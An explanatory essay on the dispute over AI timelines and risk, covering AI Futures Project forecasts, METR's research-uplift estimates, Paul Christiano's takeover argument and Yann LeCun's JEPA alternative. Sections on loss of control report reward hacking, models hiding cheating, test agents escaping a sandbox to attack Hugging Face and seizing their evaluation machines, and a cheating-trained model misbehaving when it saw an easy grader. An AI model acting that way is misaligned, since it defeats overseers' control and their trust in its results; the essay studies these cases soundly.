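# The dispute over AI risk, capability timelines and the limits of current architectures

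## The two questions in dispute and the terms they need

Researchers who study artificial intelligence disagree about two questions that public argument tends to treat as one. The technical question is whether today's AI methods can produce machines that match or pass human ability, and how soon. The main such method is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns first to predict the next piece of text and then to be useful. The other question is whether machines that capable would endanger people, up to mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Here, "catastrophic risk" means the chance of an outcome on that scale.

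In November 2026, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Neither man questioned the proof. Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence for his claim, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted, while LeCun judged it by what machines can do in driving and robotics. Their dispute is partly about what "superintelligence" means and partly about what the machines can become, which depends on how people build them.

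### How current systems are made

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. These weights are not set by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts them slightly whenever the network makes an error, and over many rounds the layers come to respond to patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote to inform governments, gives the example of an image network in which early layers might respond to edges and deeper ones to faces.

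Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw most heavily on the parts of the input that matter for the part it is processing. For example, when the model processes a pronoun, it can draw on the earlier words that show what the pronoun refers to.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In every example, an LLM's task is to predict what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information, but developers have not yet adapted it to a particular use.

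Developers do much of the fitting through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good outcomes and penalise it for bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects what human raters prefer and sometimes comes from an automatic check. Automatic checks work well for verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can confirm quickly, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in every major general-purpose model.

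That dependence on checkable answers explains much of the argument over the Riemann proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that the ability involved does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expected the methods to generalise to anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI"; the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his reaction in full in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Both views could be right, because if AI research is mostly testable, a system could be bad at planning weddings and still speed up the development of its successors.

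Most current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without this step answered "sugar cube" and then justified that answer for every line of the riddle. A model with it considered a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean, and chose the bean because it fitted best. The second model used more computing power. Generally, developers can now improve answers by using more computation when a model is answering, as well as through larger training runs.

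An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It needs ordinary software around it, called a harness or, by some writers, scaffolding. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, a harness usually assembles prompts, retrieves stored memory, calls the model, runs tools and manages approvals. The harness's design makes a large difference. Engineers at Anthropic divided a coding job among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and got working applications from autonomous sessions that lasted several hours.

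A harness also relies on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and better models can make those assumptions obsolete. In one example from Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers added resets because a Claude model tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of the text it could hold at once.

The phrase "current methods" is somewhat ambiguous. A critic may use it to mean a transformer that predicts text, while a forecaster may mean the same transformer after heavy reinforcement learning, inside a harness, with other copies of the model helping to improve it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, grants in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that today's models may be far from human level at learning continually from experience, but suggests that very large file systems, regular updates to the weights and quick training on new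 tasks might make up for it. Whether that would count as the current architecture succeeding or as a new one is partly a matter of labelling, and people who say that current architectures will fail should specify which of these systems they mean.

### Four claims that travel together

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, drew a much longer conclusion from the Riemann proof than Musk did. As Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* (2026) reported, he reasoned that AI research is intellectually easier than proving the hypothesis, so models can automate it and improve themselves. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI speeds up the development of its successors and they speed it up further. Arguments of this shape run together four claims:

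1. Current methods can reach a given level of capability.
2. They will do so by a given date.
3. Systems at that level would be hard to control.
4. The result could be catastrophic.

Each step of Wang's argument needs its own support. The first is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty of proving a theorem is intellectual, while research also takes experiments, equipment and time. He concedes nearly as much when he names know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation as the remaining hurdles.

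Someone can deny the capability claim, saying that LLMs lack some essential ingredient, and still expect dangerous AI soon. The date then depends on when somebody finds the ingredient and how long it takes to build with it, and we can't infer that timing just from the claim that an idea is missing. The denial changes the forecast very little if the idea turns up in two years, but a great deal if it takes forty.

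Kokotajlo bases his argument for short delays on the automation of AI research. The two gaps he finds most plausible are continual learning and data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. He doubts that closing either is necessary for AI to accelerate AI research dramatically. Once research accelerates, he expects new paradigms to follow soon, including the ones critics say are missing. On this view, today's models could have the limits sceptics describe, and AI could still overcome them within the decade.

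However, the argument still requires current methods to automate most AI research, which is a narrower version of the capability claim. A sceptic who thinks research itself requires the missing ingredient has no reason to accept it. Computing power may also be a constraint. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites a study which found that the largest past advances in algorithms depended on big increases in computing power to develop and validate them. If that pattern holds, automated researchers could have too few chips to test their ideas.

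Even if the first two claims were settled, the question of control would remain open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Whether that happens depends on what the systems pursue, what access people give them and how well safeguards work. The best-known arguments that it could happen do not mention LLMs. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, three years before the transformer, describes an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. No discovery about the limits of text prediction would refute this scenario, though it may seem far-fetched.

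LeCun's position also shows that the two questions are independent. TRT Haber's *Meta'nın yapay zeka şefi* reported that in March 2025 he accepted that AI could eventually become more capable than people. But he expected people to remain its boss, as if they worked with a superintelligent staff, and he called the takeover scenario a science-fiction cliché. His confidence about control is therefore separate from his doubts about LLMs and needs its own reasons.

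Dates matter to control indirectly, because they determine how long people have to prepare. Zvi writes that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027. A person could share that view and still be fairly relaxed about superintelligence built in 2060.

The step from lost control to catastrophe is also somewhat ambiguous. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Catastrophe does not require loss of control either, since people could use a perfectly obedient system to make a biological weapon.

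### What the dates are dates of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar milestone but the least useful. Roughly, it means AI that can do almost everything a person can. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The two dates are 69 years apart, although one would expect them to be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

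The AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term and instead gives dates for narrower milestones. The first two milestones concern AI companies' own work, and the others concern ability in general.

| Milestone | Test, in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 version |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company could remove all its human programmers, and the work would go as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI |
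| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also matches a research staff in which everyone has the best researcher's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, stands twice as far above the best humans as they stand above the median professional |

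An AI counts as a SAR if a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers working without AI. In the group's earlier work, a SAR had to equal the best researchers running 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers, but the newer definition drops both multipliers. Forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" from different years may therefore refer to different levels of capability.

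None of these tests involves a body. A TED-AI could take over remote office work while robots still cannot load a dishwasher, so LeCun's examples of driving and household robots count against some uses of "superintelligence" but not against this milestone. If one person expects "human-level AI" in 2028 and means remote work, and another says it is 20 years off and means plumbing as well, they might still agree about what AI will be able to do in every year in between.

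People also disagree about how long it would take to get from one milestone to the next. Zvi expects a SAR to lead quickly to AI that is better at everything, because the SAR would build it. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives. Other people forecast the date of an event in the world, such as a visible AI takeover or the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come before anyone notices it.

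Even with the milestone fixed, a date can mean different things. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, had AI passing the human level in the middle of 2027, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it. That was the single most likely year. A median, the date by which the forecaster gives even odds, falls later when there is a long tail of slow outcomes, and at the time Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's 2030. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The group replied, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, that major outlets had compared its old most likely year with its new median and so overstated the change. (The forecasts had lengthened, only by less.)

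Most of these dates are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts, for example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments to impose a pause can reject the forecast dates and still agree with the forecasters on everything about the technology.

### Two camps, loosely drawn

Capability forecasters here means people who expect current methods, extended and partly automated, to reach dangerous capability soon. Architecture sceptics hold that systems built on LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence without a basic change of design. Kokotajlo is a convenient representative of the first group and LeCun of the second, but the labels describe tendencies, and neither group agrees internally on all four claims.

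The forecasters differ a good deal. In late 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called that timescale an outlier and described a consensus, even among people who fear extreme risks, that such risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi, who shares most of their worries, puts the chance of that somewhat below half.

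Some people doubt the early dates without objecting to the architecture. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his case on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Their work is messier than a benchmark, and the tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than the forecasts imply. His objection is to the measurements, and it would hold even if LLMs had no built-in limit.

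## The case that current methods will produce dangerous AI within a few years

The capability forecasters rely on measurements like the ones Naam disputes, but not on any single chart. Their argument is roughly that AI has improved steadily for years and nobody has found the point at which it must stop. They say AI companies are now training AI to do AI research, which suits current training methods because a computer can check many of the results. Once AI speeds up its own development, many years of ordinary progress could fit into one. They also argue that the training that produces these abilities rewards whatever scores well, which often differs from what the developers wanted.

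The fullest statements of this case come from the AI Futures Project, which simulates the process, and from Paul Christiano, who gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano co-invented the standard method of training models on human preferences and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. The two sources reach similar dates by different methods, but the dates are not independent. Both sources revised them sharply after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

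### No ceiling in sight

According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano cited as evidence for the trend a test built from freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. AI systems now do about 40% of these jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also judged that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the decade before.

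BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's argument that what has happened in mathematics could also happen in machine learning research, because the two are a lot alike. He granted that machine learning research is messier and needs more computing power, but companies also put far more money and attention into automating it. He accepts that progress must slow eventually, but sees no evidence that it will in the next four years.

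In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo writes that people have spent ten years naming limits of the current approach, and that the approach has overcome nearly all of them. The two exceptions he still takes seriously are continual learning and data efficiency. This is a reasonable argument for putting little trust in the next such claim, but it can't show that the next limit is like the previous ones. A sceptic may reply that the easy limits were overcome first.

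Older forecasts also give some support, since several predicted slower progress than has occurred. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain and got a median of 2050 for AGI. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

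### *AI 2027* and its score

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that are good at many things, especially AI research. During 2027, the systems progress from automating all of the company's coding to superintelligence, with a Chinese rival close behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, a co-author suggested at publication that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress would be faster in only about one future in five.

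The story makes many specific predictions, and its writers Lifland and Kokotajlo scored those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. For each quantity, they compared the real pace of progress with the scenario's, and in aggregate the real pace was about 65% as fast. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so they averaged by category instead. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that agents would impress in demonstrations but bungle real tasks. They had also expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but its real lead was two months at most.

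That 65% is an average of widely varying results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that "uplift", the speed-up AI gives to the companies' own software research, was only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. By August the group put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. It also recorded some clearly wrong predictions: China had not merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described.

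The scenario probably deserves a fair amount of credit for its near-term predictions, but the dates for its dramatic events had not yet arrived.

A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can yet score AI 2027's claims about alignment, meaning whether the systems really have the goals their developers intended. Alignment does not yet have a numerical measure, as revenue and benchmark performance do.

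### How the forecasting model works

The group takes its dates from a simulation, the AI Futures Model, and then adjusts them by judgement. Only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

The December 2025 version starts from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The forecasters extend this trend until it reaches the horizon they think an automated coder would need. They then convert that point into "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Three things can bend the line:

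- Growth in chips, money and staff may slow, which delays the date.
- AI may speed up AI research, which brings the date closer.
- Each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last. The authors expect this because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a plain exponential never gets there.

The simulation runs many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the spread of results becomes the forecast.

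After coding, the model covers "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Automated coders carry out experiments faster, but computing power limits how many they can run, so the quality of the choices eventually matters more. The simulation reaches a SAR when AI taste matches that of the best human researcher. Good ideas get harder to find as research advances, while AI gets better at finding them. If AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even without extra chips. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years.

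A serious weakness of the time-horizon anchor, as the forecasters who use it admit, is that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time and simple exponential growth, that change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier. People also disagree about how strongly the trend curves upward, which can produce vastly different dates.

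So in August the group added a second anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that AI contributes is uplift minus one, and they assume that this quantity grows exponentially. The simplest version needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder:

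months remaining = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. In the full model, the growth rate can also change as AI takes over more of the work.

The present value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff reported about 4. If we put 1.04 into the formula, the date moves to spring 2030. If we put in 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's surveys, it moves to late spring 2027. The range is surprisingly narrow for such different measurements because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low start. This is also why the result depends so heavily on the growth continuing.

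A third anchor extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he became a little more confident as a result. The agreement should count for somewhat less because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift figures.

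### How the dates moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 | First forecast, published with *AI 2027* |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | New model, with less speed-up from AI before full automation of coding |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents |
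| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | New anchors and updated evidence |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors: likely in 2027 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author | The same |

The rows do not all refer to the same milestone. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* required a superhuman coder to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, a somewhat higher bar than the one for an automated coder. The bar for a SAR is higher still, so the last revision is larger than it looks. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

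The forecasters were also less certain than the medians alone show. In his August forecast, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### What a miss of this size means

According to METR's report, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on experiments, and extra labour does not supply the chips needed to run them.

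Less than three months earlier, under Kokotajlo's model distribution, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. To make a new forecast, the group kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the observed speed-up of 1.7. In the remaining futures, the median date for a SAR was February 2027.

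The simplest interpretation is that the model's dates were too late. The December revision had pushed them back by three to five years, largely because it assumed that AI would help research less before it could automate all coding. If METR is right, that help has arrived five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* schedule. Kokotajlo had noted in December that his intuition pointed to earlier dates, but that he was mostly following the model.

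However, a model that was this far off is a poor guide to what happens next. The February median comes entirely from runs to which the model gave a low probability, and the filter also keeps everything else that happened in those runs. In the typical surviving run, AI research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research give this some support, putting Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on research tasks with checkable answers. Adding the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026 moved the dates later again, because the two points together imply slower growth than most of the surviving runs had.

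The model gave this measurement a 4% chance, which is some reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. METR's range includes speed-ups that were much more likely under the model, and Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. But the estimate has some earlier support, because Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5. He thinks the forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, in which case part of November's jump was a late reaction to information they already had.

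Several simpler methods do not use the filtered simulation. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives a SAR between July and September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Using staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. None of the three includes further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But they rely heavily on data from one company, and all would be less accurate if its figures were too optimistic.

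A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* uses Cotra's forecast of 2050 to show that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses. The forecast got the growth in spending and chips nearly right, but assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. In the AI Futures Model, the effect of AI on research before full automation seems to be such a guess, and the authors have revised it substantially in both directions. The miss is therefore good evidence for dates earlier than August's, but weak evidence for any particular month. The authors could not reach strong conclusions about what went wrong.

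### Why its holders expect to lose control

None of this would be a catastrophe if the resulting systems did what people wanted, but Christiano doubts that they would, for reasons he explains in his first lecture. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Christiano (2026) says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover.

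His argument starts with the scoring in reinforcement learning. If the scoring has gaps, a model can do well by exploiting them, and over many tasks it may come to seek the score itself. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but that also rewards cheating they don't catch, and some models have learned to hide it. In the next step, as Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises it, such a system comes to regard the rules, and the people who impose them, as obstacles. A capable enough system could then get the best score by taking control of the scoring, and might need to take control of much else to keep that control.

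The nearest real example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks in an environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared channel, and some 700 took part in the attack. They also took over the machines running their evaluation. Christiano sees nearly the whole course of a takeover attempt in this incident. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

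Those two missing parts are also what people most dispute, and an experiment at Anthropic bears on them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which taught it to cheat. It cheated readily on tests, but it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things, however, if they told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

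This supports the first half of Christiano's argument fairly well, since training on bad tasks did produce a score-seeker. But it counts against the idea that score-seeking spreads into everything a model does, because the bad behaviour stayed within situations that looked like tests. That limit may be less reassuring than it seems, because an AI that runs research for a company would be working toward measured results most of the time, so much of its work might look like a test.

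Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, accepts that a break-in like July's could escalate with a much stronger model, but suspects many people reject this step. He lists several ways it could end better: the AI might get its reward and lose interest, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

The AI Futures Project worries more about what a SAR would build. It thinks companies are not on track to align one. If they use a misaligned SAR to design its successors, those successors may be misaligned too, and the work may move so fast that people have little chance to check it. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so developers will have to rely on AI to review AI. He predicted in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*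 that training on human preferences, the method he helped invent, will probably break down at some point. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

Christiano puts numbers on these risks but insists that they are subjective. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not. On the podcast he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10% than 1%. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. His estimate rose because of the mathematics results and METR's report, not because of any new discovery about the goals of AI systems, so the increase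 mostly reflects having less time to solve the same problem.

He and the AI Futures Project both want developers to slow down, and both think theft makes this harder. A company that stops because its newest model looks dangerous still has to protect that model. Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the weights. If that happened, the company would face a rival with the same dangerous system and less reason to wait.

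## The case that current architectures cannot reach human-level intelligence

The forecasts of dangerous AI within a few years depend on systems built with current methods taking over most AI research before those methods reach a limit. Several prominent researchers think the limit will come first, though they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start the company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), thinks language is too narrow a source of training data and that models shouldn't try to predict every detail of their data. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to learning by imitation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to the way neural networks generalise. Answering one researcher's objection often leaves the others unanswered, and the remedies they propose partly conflict.

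LeCun has no doubt that human-level machines will exist one day, but he thinks the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs to get there. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how such machines might change science.

### Is text too narrow a source?

LeCun's best-known argument is a sum. In the version that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported in November, a typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the roughly word-sized pieces into which developers cut text. This is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, it comes to:

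20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received about 100 terabytes of data through the eyes alone, roughly the amount the largest LLMs receive in pretraining. He concludes that AI will never reach the human level by training only on text.

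In early 2024, LeCun gave an older version of the calculation, with very different figures, in TIME's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
| Rate of the optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Visual data by age four | About 1,150 terabytes | About 115 terabytes |
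| Child's data compared with the LLM's | Over 50 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

The child's lead over LLMs in data has almost disappeared, mostly because LeCun now uses a tenth of the old data rate for the optic nerve. His conclusion hasn't changed, which suggests it never depended much on the number of bytes and depends more on his view that people never wrote down most of what they know, because they learned it as babies by watching the world. TIME's interviewer objected that text holds the whole history of human knowledge, while a small child's vision holds mostly basic facts about space. LeCun answered that most knowledge is this kind of basic common sense, and that LLMs have no access to it.

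The usual reply to LeCun's calculation is that bytes measure storage, not information. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes by his figures, as much as the text of some 10,000 books, and learns almost nothing. Vision is highly redundant, since each moment looks nearly the same as the one before. Redundancy can help a learner, because the regularities in what we see are what a child has to discover, but the number of bytes still doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

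People who have been blind from birth are a more difficult case for the argument. Their optic nerves deliver almost no data, yet they develop ordinary human intelligence, so a person can do without the 115 terabytes. Their example doesn't show that text is enough, because they still get a lot of physical experience through touch, hearing and movement.

The premise is also somewhat out of date, because many models now learn from images as well as text, and reinforcement learning adds a good deal of trial and error. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, describes a transformer that the company trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. LeCun could be right about systems that learn only from text, but we could conclude little from that about the systems companies are building.

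### Predicting abstract states instead of pixels

LeCun's better argument against models like Atlas is that they predict the wrong thing. An LLM can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, because the list is finite. Nobody can do the same for the next frame of a video. There are far too many possible frames to list, and most of the details in a frame, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, can't be worked out from earlier frames. LeCun calls the problem mathematically intractable. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he thinks video generators only hide it by inventing plausible details.

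His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which ignores the details it cannot predict. He compares this with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Physicists had to work out that law themselves, whereas a JEPA is supposed to learn such simplified descriptions from data.

It consists of two neural networks that learn together. An encoder, E, turns an observation such as a camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor, P, takes this embedding and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next observation. Slightly simplified from *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper that uses one such design, training tries to make this quantity small:

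‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t and aₜ is the action. The squared part measures how far the predicted embedding is from the one the encoder produces when the next observation arrives. On its own, it would reward an encoder that gave the same output for every image, because the predictor would then never be wrong. This failure is called collapse. The term R(E) penalises it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, lists several rival ways to prevent collapse.

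A trained predictor of this kind is a world model because it predicts how an action will change a situation. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. It then runs the predictor on many possible sequences of actions and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. Because it compares embeddings, it doesn't have to generate an image of the cup. For longer plans, LeCun wants several levels of prediction, with the higher ones dropping more detail and predicting further ahead.

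The world model is one part of the architecture that LeCun (2023) described in slides for a talk at MIT. The architecture also includes a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a cost module that computes "discomfort", an actor that searches for the best actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the other parts for each task.

LeCun considers this search essential to intelligence and says a pure LLM doesn't do it. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, without comparing whole answers to find the best. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and says such systems are no longer pure LLMs.

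That concession matters because the systems in the capability forecasts use reinforcement learning and harnesses, so they aren't pure LLMs either. LeCun can still object that searching through text is much less efficient than searching through abstract states, but this is an objection about cost, and companies have been willing to spend a great deal.

LeCun has also been inconsistent about how firm the limit is. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that in June he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". The second position is easier to defend, but someone who holds it disagrees with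 the forecasters about when language models could reach human-level intelligence, not about whether they could.

### What AMI Labs has shown so far

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but has published little that would settle the argument. The most useful results come from JEPA models that began at Meta. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), one of these models, V-JEPA 2-AC, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a planner that generates pixels needs about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. This is good evidence that predicting abstract states takes less computation, but 16 seconds is still far too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling glass.

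LeCun also points out that V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in video. This suggests that a network can learn some basic physics by watching, as he has long predicted. However, noticing an impossible event is much easier than planning a day's work in a kitchen.

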